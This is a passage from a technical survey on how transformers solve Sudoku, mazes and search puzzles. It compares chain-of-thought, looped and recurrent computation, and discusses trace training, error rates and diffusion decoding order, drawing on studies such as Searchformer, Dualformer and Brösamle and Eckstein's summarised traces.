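The order-2 Sudoku from earlier has 12 blank cells. A chain that fills in one cell per step needs 12 steps, while the idealised recurrent solver needs two passes. In the 4×4 maze, breadth-first search marks ten cells besides the start in six rounds. Constraint propagation and breadth-first search suit loops because many of their steps do not depend on one another.

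Loops have less of an advantage on puzzles that require guessing. A depth-first solver must follow a guess to a contradiction before it knows which guess to try next, so its computation is deep as well as large. A network could instead follow both values of every guess in parallel, but this saves time only if the network is wide enough to hold all the branches, and 30 two-way guesses produce over a billion. Xu and Sato's looped construction needs a network whose size grows with the size of the graph, and they consider only graphs of polynomial size.

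In *To CoT or To Loop?*, an earlier version of the work, Xu and Sato (2025) kept the loop's memory roughly proportional to the input size. They then had to assume that all the intermediate results needed at any one time would fit in that memory, which they did not have to assume for CoT. This version is closer to a recurrent Sudoku solver, which has a fixed-size hidden state.

Xu and Sato also prove a gap between the two methods when both run for very few iterations. TCᵏ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of about (log *n*)ᵏ. A transformer with about (log *n*)ᵏ loops can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while one with the same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹.

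This is because a short chain has few possible texts. If each token is one of two symbols and *n* is 1,024, a chain of log₂ *n* tokens has ten tokens and 1,024 possible texts. A shallow circuit can check all of them at once and pick the one the transformer would have written. Ten tokens therefore add no more power than a fixed number of extra layers, whereas ten loops make the computation ten times as deep.

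This gap depends on the conjecture that TCᵏ⁻¹ is smaller than TCᵏ, and the theorem no longer establishes it once the chain can have polynomial length. The comparison also counts one loop as equal to one token, although a loop recomputes every position and a token adds only one. Xu and Sato acknowledge that this may look unfair, but argue that the two take similar amounts of time because much of the hardware sits idle during token generation, waiting for data from memory.

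Their experiments on small transformers show the same trade-off. On a reachability task with 32-node graphs, the looped model reached 99.0% accuracy with six loops. The chain-of-thought model reached 88.2% with 32 written steps and 100% with 64.

CoT has one formal advantage, which comes from choosing tokens at random. Assuming another standard conjecture, Xu and Sato prove that this randomness lets a chain estimate certain counts that a loop without randomness cannot. The result has little bearing on ordinary Sudokus, which have only one solution to count. It also doesn't cover recurrent solvers that add randomness to their hidden state.

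### Summarising the trace

In an ordinary CoT, the context (the text the model can draw on) grows with the running time of the search, even though a depth-first Sudoku solver needs no more memory for a long search than for a short one. In a summarised CoT, the model writes several steps, summarises the current state, and continues with only that summary in its context.

Brösamle and Eckstein proved that this is enough to simulate a Turing machine. The total text still grows with the machine's running time, but the context grows only with the memory the machine uses. The depth and width the transformer needs also depend on memory instead of time.

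The model has to write summaries at the right intervals. Suppose a summary takes 500 tokens. If the model writes one after every 10 steps, almost all of its text is summaries. If it waits for a million steps, the context has to hold a million tokens. Writing 500 tokens of steps between summaries only doubles the amount of text, and the context never has to hold more than about 1,500 tokens.

A model that works this way is much like a recurrent solver, except that its state is text. Failed guesses disappear from the context, but if the model copies a digit wrongly into a summary, it can no longer check that digit against the earlier text.

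### Many branches in one vector

A chain of continuous thought is a method between CoT and loops. At the end of each pass, the model appends its last hidden vector to the input instead of choosing a token, then runs again. Zhu, Hao and colleagues showed in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that one such vector can represent many branches of a search at once.

Take a graph with arrows from S to A and B, from A to C, and from B to D. A fifth node, E, has no arrows. The question is whether S leads to D or to E. A written chain that names one node at a time has to choose between A and B. If it chooses A, it reaches the dead end C and has to go back. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, each node has its own vector, at right angles to all the others, and the successive thoughts are

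```
thought 0:  S
thought 1:  (S + A + B) / √3
thought 2:  (S + A + B + C + D) / √5
```

Each thought is the sum of the vectors for all the nodes the search has reached so far, scaled to length 1. The transformer needs only two layers to produce the next thought. The first layer copies the two ends of each arrow into a single position. The second attends to the arrows that start at a node already in the sum and adds the nodes they point to. A small network then removes noise and makes the weights equal. To answer the question, the model compares thought 2 with the two candidates. The match is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for D and zero for E.

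The number of thoughts needed depends on the graph's diameter, which is the longest distance between two nodes. The best known construction for a written chain takes about *n*² steps for a graph with *n* nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a written chain could take fewer, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. *MUX* (2026) gives a related result, in which the search can recover from each vector both the full set of reached nodes and the newly reached ones. Breadth-first search needs this distinction because it continues from the newly reached nodes.

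The construction needs vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are nodes, which means around 900 for a completely open 30×30 maze. Sudoku poses a bigger problem, because a branch of the search is a whole combination of digits. Suppose two neighbouring cells can hold either 2 and 4 or 4 and 2. If the network adds up one vector for each digit in each cell, the sum for these two options is

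(cell 1 is 2) + (cell 2 is 4) + (cell 1 is 4) + (cell 2 is 2)

The two illegal options, 2 and 2 or 4 and 4, have the same sum. The vector records which digits are possible in each cell, as a list of candidates does, but not which digits belong together. Giving every combination its own direction would avoid this, but the number of directions would grow exponentially with the number of blank cells.

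A network that can hold several branches at once may not learn to do so. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found signs of this only in small models trained from scratch, where width mattered much more than depth. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports several simultaneous chains in language models trained with a different method on math problems, so the failure may depend on the training.

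### The arithmetic of errors

Even a chain that is long enough in theory can fail because of a single mistake, as Wang and colleagues point out. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error ruins the answer, a chain of *N* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ:

| Errors per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0% |
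| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right almost never completes 10,000 of them without an error. To succeed 90% of the time, it can make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same on every puzzle. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the puzzles and two errors per 1,000 steps on the other half. Its average is still one error per 1,000 steps, but it solves 57% of puzzles that take 1,000 steps and 50% of those that take 10,000. Calculating from the average error rate can therefore underestimate how often long chains succeed.

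The assumption that any error ruins the answer is even less secure, because a model may notice a mistake and fix it. If a model makes an average of one error per 1,000 steps but repairs 99% of them, it leaves one unrepaired error per 100,000 steps and has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 steps without one. It would make about ten errors along the way, so if each repair took 50 extra steps, the chain would be about 5% longer.

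In Sudoku, a wrong digit usually leads to a contradiction eventually, so a model can often detect that it made a mistake, but the contradiction does not show which digit was wrong. If the model wrongly crosses out the correct candidate and never reconsiders it, backtracking over its other guesses cannot help. If it runs out of options, it should start again, because a well-posed puzzle has a solution and there must have been an error. Mazes offer less warning, because a path that is two steps too long breaks no rule along the way.

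Repair can also fail. A model that misread the puzzle may misread it again when it checks its work, and a mistaken correction can make a correct step wrong. The calculation therefore needs to include how often a model fixes its mistakes, as well as its error rate per token.

Very low error rates are possible even on long traces. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a small transformer to copy a search program. Using summaries, it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test Sudokus, with traces of at least a million tokens each. If errors were independent and always fatal, this would mean fewer than one error in about 12 million tokens. The program's next step is always determined, so the result is weak evidence of how often a general language model makes mistakes when it has to find its own method.

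A recurrent solver can overwrite its errors, so its chance of success depends less on how many passes it makes than on whether those passes move the hidden state towards the correct solution or a wrong one.

### Expressing, learning and executing a solution

Saying that a model "cannot" solve a puzzle can mean three things. The strongest is that the model cannot express the solution, so no choice of weights would work. The TC⁰ results are claims of this kind, but they hold only for growing inputs and under unproven conjectures. More training data cannot overcome such a limit, though more tokens or loops may.

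A model may also be unable to learn a solution that it could express. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train to imitate finite-state machines, even where suitable weights can be constructed. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned models for continuous thought, and the models learned a shortcut instead of searching in parallel.

Wang and colleagues do not distinguish between these two claims in discussing their experiments. They trained ordinary transformers on Sudoku-Extreme and found that deeper ones did better, though even very deep ones were far from perfect. They take this as support for the conjectured limits of transformers. But every grid was 9×9, so the result cannot show what happens as puzzles grow, and the training may have failed to find weights that work.

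Finally, a model may have learned a sound method but fail to execute it reliably. It may copy a digit wrongly or reach its token limit during a search. Researchers can test for this by giving the same model more tokens, several attempts or a program that checks its answers. If it then solves more puzzles without further training, it had already learned a method that works at least some of the time. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from a score of 0% alone, because a model that is cut off after 20,000 correct steps scores the same as one that never learned the rules.

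## Transformers trained to write out a search through mazes

When researchers train a small transformer from scratch on one kind of puzzle, they know all of its training data, which helps them tell whether it lacks a method or only fails to carry it out. Lehnert and colleagues did this with mazes in 2024, comparing transformers trained to write out the search and then the solution with transformers trained to write only the solution.

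### How A\* becomes text

A\* keeps two sets of cells. The frontier holds cells found but not yet explored, and the closed set holds the explored ones. A\* scores each cell by its number of steps from the start plus an estimate of the steps left to the goal. In a maze this estimate is the Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. A\* always explores the frontier cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed set and adds its open neighbours to the frontier. The estimate is never too high, so A\* has found a shortest route when it moves the goal to the closed set.

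In Lehnert and colleagues' 3×3 example, the search never leaves the left two columns:

```
         column 0   column 1
row 2       S          #
row 1       .          .
row 0       .          G
```

The program writes one line for each event, and then the route:

```
create 0 2 c0 c3
close  0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2
close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  0 0 c2 c1
create 1 0 c3 c0
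close  1 0 c3 c0
plan   0 2
plan   0 1
plan   0 0
plan   1 0
```

A `create` line adds a cell to the frontier and a `close` line moves it to the closed set. The first two numbers are the cell's column and row, and the last two are its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. After the search closes cell 0 1, two cells tie, each with distances that sum to 3. A\* explores 0 0 and reaches the goal from there. The route through 1 1 is just as short, so choosing 1 1 instead would have produced a different but equally correct trace.

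Lehnert and colleagues made two versions of the data. In one, A\* always broke ties the same way, so each maze had only one correct output and the transformer had to reproduce every token. In the other, A\* broke ties at random. The researchers then sampled 64 answers per maze and used a generous scoring rule, counting the maze as solved if any answer contained a shortest path.

### Accuracy with and without traces

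The mazes had random walls on 30% to 50% of their cells, and the models had 15, 46 or 175 million parameters. On the version with fixed tie-breaking, the trace-trained models reproduced the whole output, often thousands of tokens long, for more than 90% of the test mazes. If errors were independent, a 90% success rate on 2,000-token outputs would mean about one error per 19,000 tokens.

Solution-only models wrote outputs about a tenth as long as those of trace-trained models and did much worse. Even the smallest trace-trained model beat far larger solution-only ones. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, solution-only accuracy fell sharply, and adding parameters helped little. Solution-only models needed much more data to match the worst trace-trained models.

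The gap also grew with the size of the maze. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, repeated the comparison using 15-million-parameter models and 100,000 training mazes. The accuracy figures below use the generous 64-attempt rule:

| Maze size | Solution-only training | Trace training | Average trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 72.0% | 94.6% | 495 tokens |
| 20×20 | 56.3% | 98.3% | 851 tokens |
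| 25×25 | 39.7% | 95.2% | 1,208 tokens |
| 30×30 | 30.0% | 93.3% | 1,538 tokens |

Accuracy hardly changed as the traces tripled in length, although one would expect it to fall if small errors steadily accumulated. Scores were somewhat lower when Su and colleagues required at least three of the 64 answers to be shortest paths. Under this stricter rule, the trace-trained model solved 82.4% of the 30×30 mazes and the solution-only model solved 26.0%.

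### A figure cited without its condition

In the HRM paper, Wang and colleagues cite Lehnert's work for a much lower number, writing that a transformer with 175 million parameters and a million training examples scored below 20% on 30×30 mazes, even with 64 attempts. Lehnert and colleagues trained models of that size with and without search traces, and report that accuracy collapsed on larger mazes only for those trained without them. The figure therefore describes a model trained without traces, which Wang and colleagues don't mention.

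Their sentence is defensible in context, because it follows a discussion of transformers without CoT. But in the same paragraph they also write that puzzles with long reasoning traces are particularly difficult for CoT methods, and a reader could easily take the 20% as support for that claim. Lehnert's results suggest the opposite, because writing the trace made the large mazes solvable.

The 93.3% in the table was not measured on Maze-Hard, which includes only the generator's mazes with long routes. Wang and colleagues also trained on a hundredth as many mazes and allowed only one answer per maze.

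### Searchformer and shorter searches

Lehnert and colleagues also trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked docks. The worker cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. On 7×7 grids with two boxes, trace training helped much less than it had on mazes. A 45-million-parameter model found an optimal solution to 90.8% of 200 test puzzles when trained with traces and 86.8% when trained without them. A 747-million-parameter model trained only on solutions reached 92.2%.

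Some Sokoban search traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens, but the researchers excluded puzzles with traces above 10,000 because they would not fit in memory. The results therefore show little about puzzles that need longer traces.

The researchers then trained the model to write shorter searches. For each training puzzle, the model generated 32 answers. If the shortest one with an optimal solution was shorter than the original A\* trace, it replaced that trace in the training data. The researchers trained the model further on the new data and repeated the procedure twice more. The result, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, and its traces for those puzzles were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*.

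Some of Searchformer's improvement may come from better tie-breaking. A\* chose at random between equally promising positions, so some of its runs were shorter by luck. The researchers kept the shortest of 32 runs, which gave the model many examples of lucky choices, and it may have learned what they had in common.

### Leaving out parts of the trace

An A\* trace records a lot of bookkeeping, and Su and colleagues tested how much of it a model needs. Each time a maze came up in training, they chose at random whether to show the complete trace or one of four reduced versions:

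1. The trace without its `close` lines.
2. The same, also without the costs.
3. The same, also without a random 30% of the `create` lines.
4. No trace, only the route.

A user can make the trained Dualformer write a trace before the route or write only the route. When it wrote a trace, it found a shortest path on 97.6% of 30×30 mazes. Its traces averaged 854 tokens, a little over half the length of those from the model trained on complete traces.

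Dualformer solved 80.0% of these mazes when it wrote only the route, compared with 30.0% for a solution-only model of the same size. Both produced the same kind of output, so the improvement must come from training on traces. Writing out the trace at test time raised the score further, to 97.6%. Training on a mix of complete traces and bare answers worked less well in every proportion Su and colleagues tried, so the partial traces also mattered.

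Dualformer had not learned A\* as a general method, though. A version trained on 20×20 mazes with 30% to 50% walls solved none of 50 mazes with 10% walls and none of 50 with 20%, although mazes with fewer walls are easier for almost any search program. Su and colleagues suspect that the input was too short, since it lists every wall and an open maze has few.

### Learning from failed searches

Every A\* trace includes some useless cells but ends at the goal. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) included searches that never found an answer. It used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For 74, 24, 36 and 44 with a target of 18, one solution is 74 + 24 = 98, then 36 + 44 = 80, then 98 − 80 = 18. A search tries many other combinations first, and its trace records each one and each return to an earlier set of numbers.

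Twelve simple strategies generated 500,000 searches, of which only 57% succeeded. A 250-million-parameter transformer trained on these searches solved 51.27% of new problems. The same transformer trained on 500,000 clean solutions solved only 25.73%, even though many more of its training examples reached a correct answer. The clean solutions also contain intermediate steps, so writing steps is not enough by itself. However, they contain no examples of going back after a bad first step.

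The searching model has an advantage in test-time compute in this comparison, because it can try many combinations within its 4,096-token context, and a problem counts as solved if a correct solution appears anywhere in the trace. The model made about two arithmetic errors per trace, so a trace with errors can still lead to an answer.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, either on its own successful searches or by rewarding correct and short ones, which raised accuracy by about 5 or 6 points. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that the original search programs had failed on, and about 4% of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve. Longer problems remained impractical because a trace for five numbers instead of four can take 60,000 tokens.

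### Traces from the wrong maze

These results suggest that a model benefits from seeing how a search works. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the trace has to come from the maze being solved. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells. Some models got the correct A\* traces. Others got "swapped" traces, which came from a different maze but were followed by the correct route for the given maze.

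They used two kinds of maze. Wilson mazes, named after the algorithm that generates them, have no loops. The Searchformer-style mazes follow Lehnert's recipe of random walls. A route counted as correct if it was legal and reached the goal, even if it was not the shortest. The researchers later added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct route whatever its trace contains:

| Traces in training | Wilson mazes | After reinforcement learning | Searchformer-style mazes | After reinforcement learning |
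|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | | | |
| Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on irrelevant traces did as well as the others or better. Repeating the Searchformer-style experiment with different random starting weights, and with a different shuffling of the traces, gave similar results. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, draws the same conclusion about language models in general.

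Each swapped trace was still a real A\* search, so it could teach the network which coordinates are neighbours and how a route grows one cell at a time. The experiment shows that the trace did not have to describe the maze being solved, but traces of random tokens would better test whether the content matters at all.

The extra tokens may also help for reasons that don't depend on their meaning. The network could use the additional forward passes to work out the route while it prints something unrelated, in which case some of the computation behind the answer would be latent rather than written in the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest instead that the tokens add to the prompt in a way that makes a correct answer more likely. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

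### Checking the traces line by line

Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote a program that replays each trace and reports the first illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that is not on the frontier. When the model trained on correct traces produced a correct route on Searchformer-style mazes, its trace was valid 81.1% of the time. The original models from Lehnert's team also produced many correct routes after invalid traces.

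Valmeekam and colleagues take this as evidence that validity is an unreliable guide to correctness, but their counts show a strong link between the two before reinforcement learning. Across all five of their test sets, the model trained on Searchformer-style mazes reached a correct route after about 97% of its valid traces and only 10% of its invalid ones. The first figure is high partly by definition, because a trace counts as valid only if the route follows from it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer largely removed the link, and 53% of invalid traces then ended in a correct route.

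The group's test of a pretrained language model gives more support to the view that the meaning of the traces matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written in plain English. It solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes after solution-only training, 100.0% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On another kind of loopless maze, with longer corridors, only correct traces helped, and the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6% in the same order. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their earlier ones, but swapped traces no longer had an advantage over solution-only training.

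A trace must also carry real information when it is the model's only access to its earlier work, as in the summarised chains of Brösamle and Eckstein. A summary from a different puzzle would give the model the wrong position.

A longer trace does not always mean a harder maze. On familiar Wilson mazes, the lengths of the model's traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those of A\*. On Searchformer-style mazes, which this model had not trained on, the correlation was 0.02. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no maze, and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Trace training also transferred poorly to longer searches. A model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, but only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

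### The path-star task

Solution-only training can fail for a reason that has little to do with the difficulty of the puzzle. In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, isolated it with a very simple graph, in which several separate paths lead away from one start node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them:

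```
7 → 2 → 9 → 5
7 → 4 → 8 → 1      start 7, goal 1, answer: 7 4 8 1
```

A model can solve this by working backwards, since only one connection leads into each node after the start. From 1 it finds 8, then 4, then 7. But language models normally learn by teacher forcing, where they predict each token given all the correct earlier tokens. Once the model is given the 4, it can find the 8 by looking up the connection that begins with 4, without using the goal, and it can find every later node the same way. Only the choice between 2 and 4 requires the model to look ahead.

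The model therefore learns the shortcut quickly and then learns nothing about planning from the later tokens. When it has to write a path on its own, it picks a branch more or less at random and follows it correctly, even when it leads to the wrong end. The training caused this failure, which Bachmann and Nagarajan found in both a transformer and Mamba, an architecture that carries a state from token to token instead of using attention.

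A program that checks the answer and backtracks can often repair an accumulation of small errors, but it can help much less if the model never learned how to choose the first step.

A maze route offers the same shortcut, because the previous cells determine the next one along a corridor and only the junctions require planning. A correct A\* trace makes this planning much less difficult, because each line depends on a few earlier lines and the final route can be read off the search. This plausibly explains Lehnert's results, but it cannot explain why swapped traces worked, since they contain no information about which way to turn at a junction.

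Later work explained this failure more precisely and found some remedies. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) shows that once a model has mastered the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is hard to learn because changing any one digit flips the answer, so a partly correct rule barely does better than guessing. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), standard language models can express a solution to the path-star task, but it was still unknown whether they could learn it through teacher forcing.

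Changing the training target can help. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success when they hid the correct earlier tokens and made the model predict several tokens at once. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports a model that also learns to predict the order of upcoming tokens. On graphs with five paths of length five, it was the only tested model to reach perfect accuracy. Ordinary next-token training and predicting several tokens at once both failed.

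### Learning to search larger graphs

With suitable data, a transformer can learn to look ahead without writing any steps. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a directed graph without cycles and asked only for the next node on the way to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

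Random graphs were poor training data. Most could be solved by looking one or two steps ahead, and models trained on them failed on harder graphs. When the researchers balanced the data so that every lookahead distance was equally common, a six-layer model became nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps also solved graphs that required 13 or 14, but not more.

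Saparov and colleagues then traced how information moved through the trained networks. For each node, the network stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. If one layer stores the links from node 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5, the next can add 5 to node 1's set. The distance covered can double with every layer, and the network merges the sets for all nodes at once. This is closer to a recurrent solver's parallel search than to a written trace.

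As the graphs grew, an eight-layer transformer became very unlikely to train successfully, and making the model bigger did not help. When the model wrote out a depth-first search, it needed fewer layers but still struggled on larger graphs.

This seems to contradict the success of trace training on 30×30 mazes, which have hundreds of open cells. It probably matters that a maze cell's coordinates already show which cells could be next to it, while in Saparov's graphs the model has to find each connection in a shuffled list. The models trained on those graphs were also tiny, with vectors of only 16 numbers in several experiments, so the finding that scale does not help may not extend to models thousands of times larger.

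Training data can also be too hard. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ. By this construction, four layers can handle a diameter of 81 and five can handle 243, so a maze with a shortest path of more than 110 steps would need at least five layers. Training on graphs within the limit pushes the network towards the correct algorithm, while graphs over the limit push it towards a crude rule based on how many connections each node has. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs over the limit, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

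## Language models trained on Sudoku

Unlike mazes, hard Sudokus usually force a solver to backtrack. A language model may fail at these puzzles because writing one token after another is poorly suited to them, or because it has had too little practice. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these explanations by training models on Sudoku with and without written steps.

### Answers without steps

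Davis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a pretrained language model with about 800 million parameters, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The model read each puzzle as 81 digits, with 0 for a blank cell, and had to write the 81 digits of the solution without writing any intermediate steps.

To see where the model began to fail, they also made easier puzzles by blanking a fixed number of random cells in the same solutions. They trained a separate model for each number of blanks. Every model then gave 32 answers to each of 256 test puzzles of the kind it had trained on:

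| Blank cells | Correct answers | Puzzles with at least one correct answer in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, random | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 4, random | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| 16, random | 55.9% | 71.9% |
| 32, random | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| 45 to 64, natural puzzles | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The number of blanks cannot fully explain the zero in the last row. If errors on different cells were independent, a score of 8.7% with 32 blanks would mean the model filled each blank correctly about 93% of the time. At that rate it would solve about 1.4% of puzzles with 56 blanks, so more than 100 of its 8,192 answers would be correct. Natural Sudoku-Extreme puzzles are also harder because many of their cells depend on long chains of deductions, while a randomly blanked cell often follows directly from the digits around it.

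The model's output also got worse late in training. The share of its answers that weren't a string of 81 digits rose from 0.6% after six passes through the natural puzzles to 55% after 16. But this doesn't explain the failure either, because the model solved almost nothing at any stage. The eight saved versions that Davis and colleagues tested produced one correct solution in total.

A thousand training puzzles may be too few. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, the same size as their recurrent network, on both 1,000 puzzles and the full set of 3.8 million. It failed entirely with the smaller set and reached 16.9% with the full one, which is less than the share of easy puzzles in the collection. Writing digits from left to right cannot explain these results, because the transformer outputs the whole grid in one pass.

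Making the transformer deeper improved its performance, but making it wider did not. A wider layer can process more facts at once, but a deduction that builds on another deduction must be computed in a later layer.

Davis and colleagues saw the same pattern in transformers that apply each layer only once. They compared two networks with 3.2 million parameters each. One had 16 layers and solved 99.7% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, while the other had four layers of twice the width and solved 61.5%. Both ran inside Davis and colleagues' solver, which calls the network repeatedly and guesses when it gets stuck, so neither network had to produce its answer in a single pass.

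The success of the 16-layer network suggests that a fixed number of layers limits a model much less when the model can build on its earlier output. A language model can do this by writing out its steps.

### The order of the digits

Written steps can help even if they contain only the digits of the answer, provided that the digits come in a good order. Take the order-2 puzzle again:

```
1 . . .
. . . 2
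. . 4 .
. 3 . .
```

A model that fills the grid from left to right has to start with the second cell of row 1, where the given digits allow 2 or 4. To choose correctly, it must work out that the third cell is 3, that the fourth is therefore 4, and that this leaves 2 for the second. It has to make all three deductions in one pass, before writing anything. If it can start with the third cell instead, it writes 3, then 4, then 2, making one deduction for each digit. The digits are the same, but the model must also name each cell, because the order no longer shows where a digit belongs.

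Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained a small transformer on solutions whose digits came in the order a solver program had found them. They report that this order greatly improved performance. The model scored above 94% on 18,000 test puzzles assembled by Palm and colleagues, comparable to Palm's recurrent network, although neither the transformer nor its training objective was designed for Sudoku. They also found information about each cell's candidates inside the trained model, which had apparently learned to keep track of them without being trained to write them.

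With beam search, the model keeps several partial solutions at once and extends the most probable ones. Going from one partial solution to five raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, which suggests that these puzzles seldom forced the model to choose between equally probable digits.

A good order for filling cells can help only while propagation can determine some cell from the digits already in place. When it can't, as is often the case on Sudoku-Extreme, the model has to guess the next cell, whichever one it chooses.

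### Models that choose their own order

Shah's model learned from a solver what order to fill in the cells, but a masked diffusion model can use an order of its own. *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model trains by restoring text with random tokens missing. To generate an answer, it predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions, discards the rest and predicts again. In Sudoku, the missing tokens are the blank cells, and the model can fill them in any order.

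The rule for deciding which predictions to keep greatly affects accuracy. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) raised the accuracy of masked diffusion models on Sudoku from under 7% to about 90% without further training. They changed only this rule, so that the order of filling in cells adapted to each puzzle. The models then outperformed left-to-right language models with seven times as many parameters, even though those models had trained on the right order.

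A simple adaptive rule keeps the prediction with the highest probability. In a well-trained model, this prediction is likely to be for a cell with only one candidate left, so the rule roughly reproduces constraint propagation.

This flexibility makes training harder. A diffusion model has to learn to fill every possible pattern of gaps, whereas a left-to-right model only has to learn to continue a text from its beginning. Kim and colleagues show that some of these patterns pose computationally intractable problems. An adaptive order lets the model avoid most of these problems when it solves a puzzle.

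A second network can also learn the order in which to fill the cells. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) trained a diffusion model of about a billion parameters on a million puzzles, then used 1,000 of them to train a small network that picks the next cell. The learned order beat a random order, three rules based on the model's confidence, and the solver-based order from Shah's work by a large margin. The best order for a model may therefore differ from the one a logical solver would follow, perhaps because different deductions are easy for the model. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) also reports gains from a learned order on Sudoku and on 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

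Masked diffusion resembles latent recurrent computation in that the model recomputes its predictions for the whole grid at every step. But only the digits it has kept carry over to the next step, and under the usual rules it cannot change them later, even if it confidently chose a wrong one.

Experiments outside Sudoku show how this can limit a model. Shen and colleagues gave a diffusion model 256 attempts at each question in a math set. It found a correct answer to about 40% of the questions when it always kept its most confident predictions, and to about 80% when it filled positions in random order, although single attempts in random order were usually less accurate. Keeping the most confident predictions tended to produce similar attempts, including similar wrong ones. Keeping several partial answers with different orders and tokens improved accuracy on Countdown, the arithmetic game from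 the *Stream of Search* experiments, by 7.9 points. Davis and colleagues mention another remedy, a diffusion method called ReMDM, which allows a form of backtracking by erasing tokens it has already generated.

### Copying a search program

To solve a Sudoku that requires guesses, a left-to-right model needs to write the guesses down and abandon those that fail. Brösamle and Eckstein trained transformers from scratch to do this on Sudoku-Extreme, using traces from their depth-first solver. Each line of a trace names a cell and lists its remaining candidates, and the solver tries the first one on the list. One of their traces contains these four lines, here with comments:

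```
(1,6) 6 8     two candidates, so try 6
(2,5) 9       only 9 is possible
(3,5) none    no candidate left: a contradiction
(1,6) 8       return to the guess, with 8 remaining
```

After the last line, the 9 in row 2, column 5 no longer counts, but it is still in the text. Each solver step stays about equally difficult throughout the search, but the model must ignore more and more cancelled text.

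Brösamle and Eckstein compared these full traces with summarised ones, in which the model pauses about every 512 tokens and continues from a summary alone. The summary contains the clues and the latest line for each cell on the current branch. This keeps everything the search still needs, because the latest line for a guessed cell lists only the digits the solver has not yet ruled out.

With summaries, a network with six layers and 19 million parameters learned the method well, and adding layers brought little improvement. Brösamle and Eckstein then trained networks of the same size on full traces, each with a different limit on trace length, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Every network failed on puzzles whose traces were much longer than its limit, which was unsurprising because transformers often do badly on texts longer than those they were trained on. But the network with the highest limit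 also did badly on traces well short of 16,384 tokens.

They tried three changes to this last network:

- Training it on 50 billion tokens instead of 20 billion improved its accuracy on short traces, but accuracy still fell sharply on long ones.
- Computing with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made no real difference.
- Adding two layers made it nearly perfect up to the full 16,384 tokens.

Full traces therefore seem to need a larger network than summarised ones for the same search. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that six layers might be enough with longer training and different settings.

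The benefit of summaries is greatest on searches longer than any in training. Brösamle and Eckstein trained four larger networks, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, on summarised traces. They tested each on 10,000 random test puzzles and on the 100 hardest:

| Longest trace in training | Random test puzzles solved | Hardest 100 solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 99.34% | 69 |
| 4,096 tokens | 99.96% | 92 |
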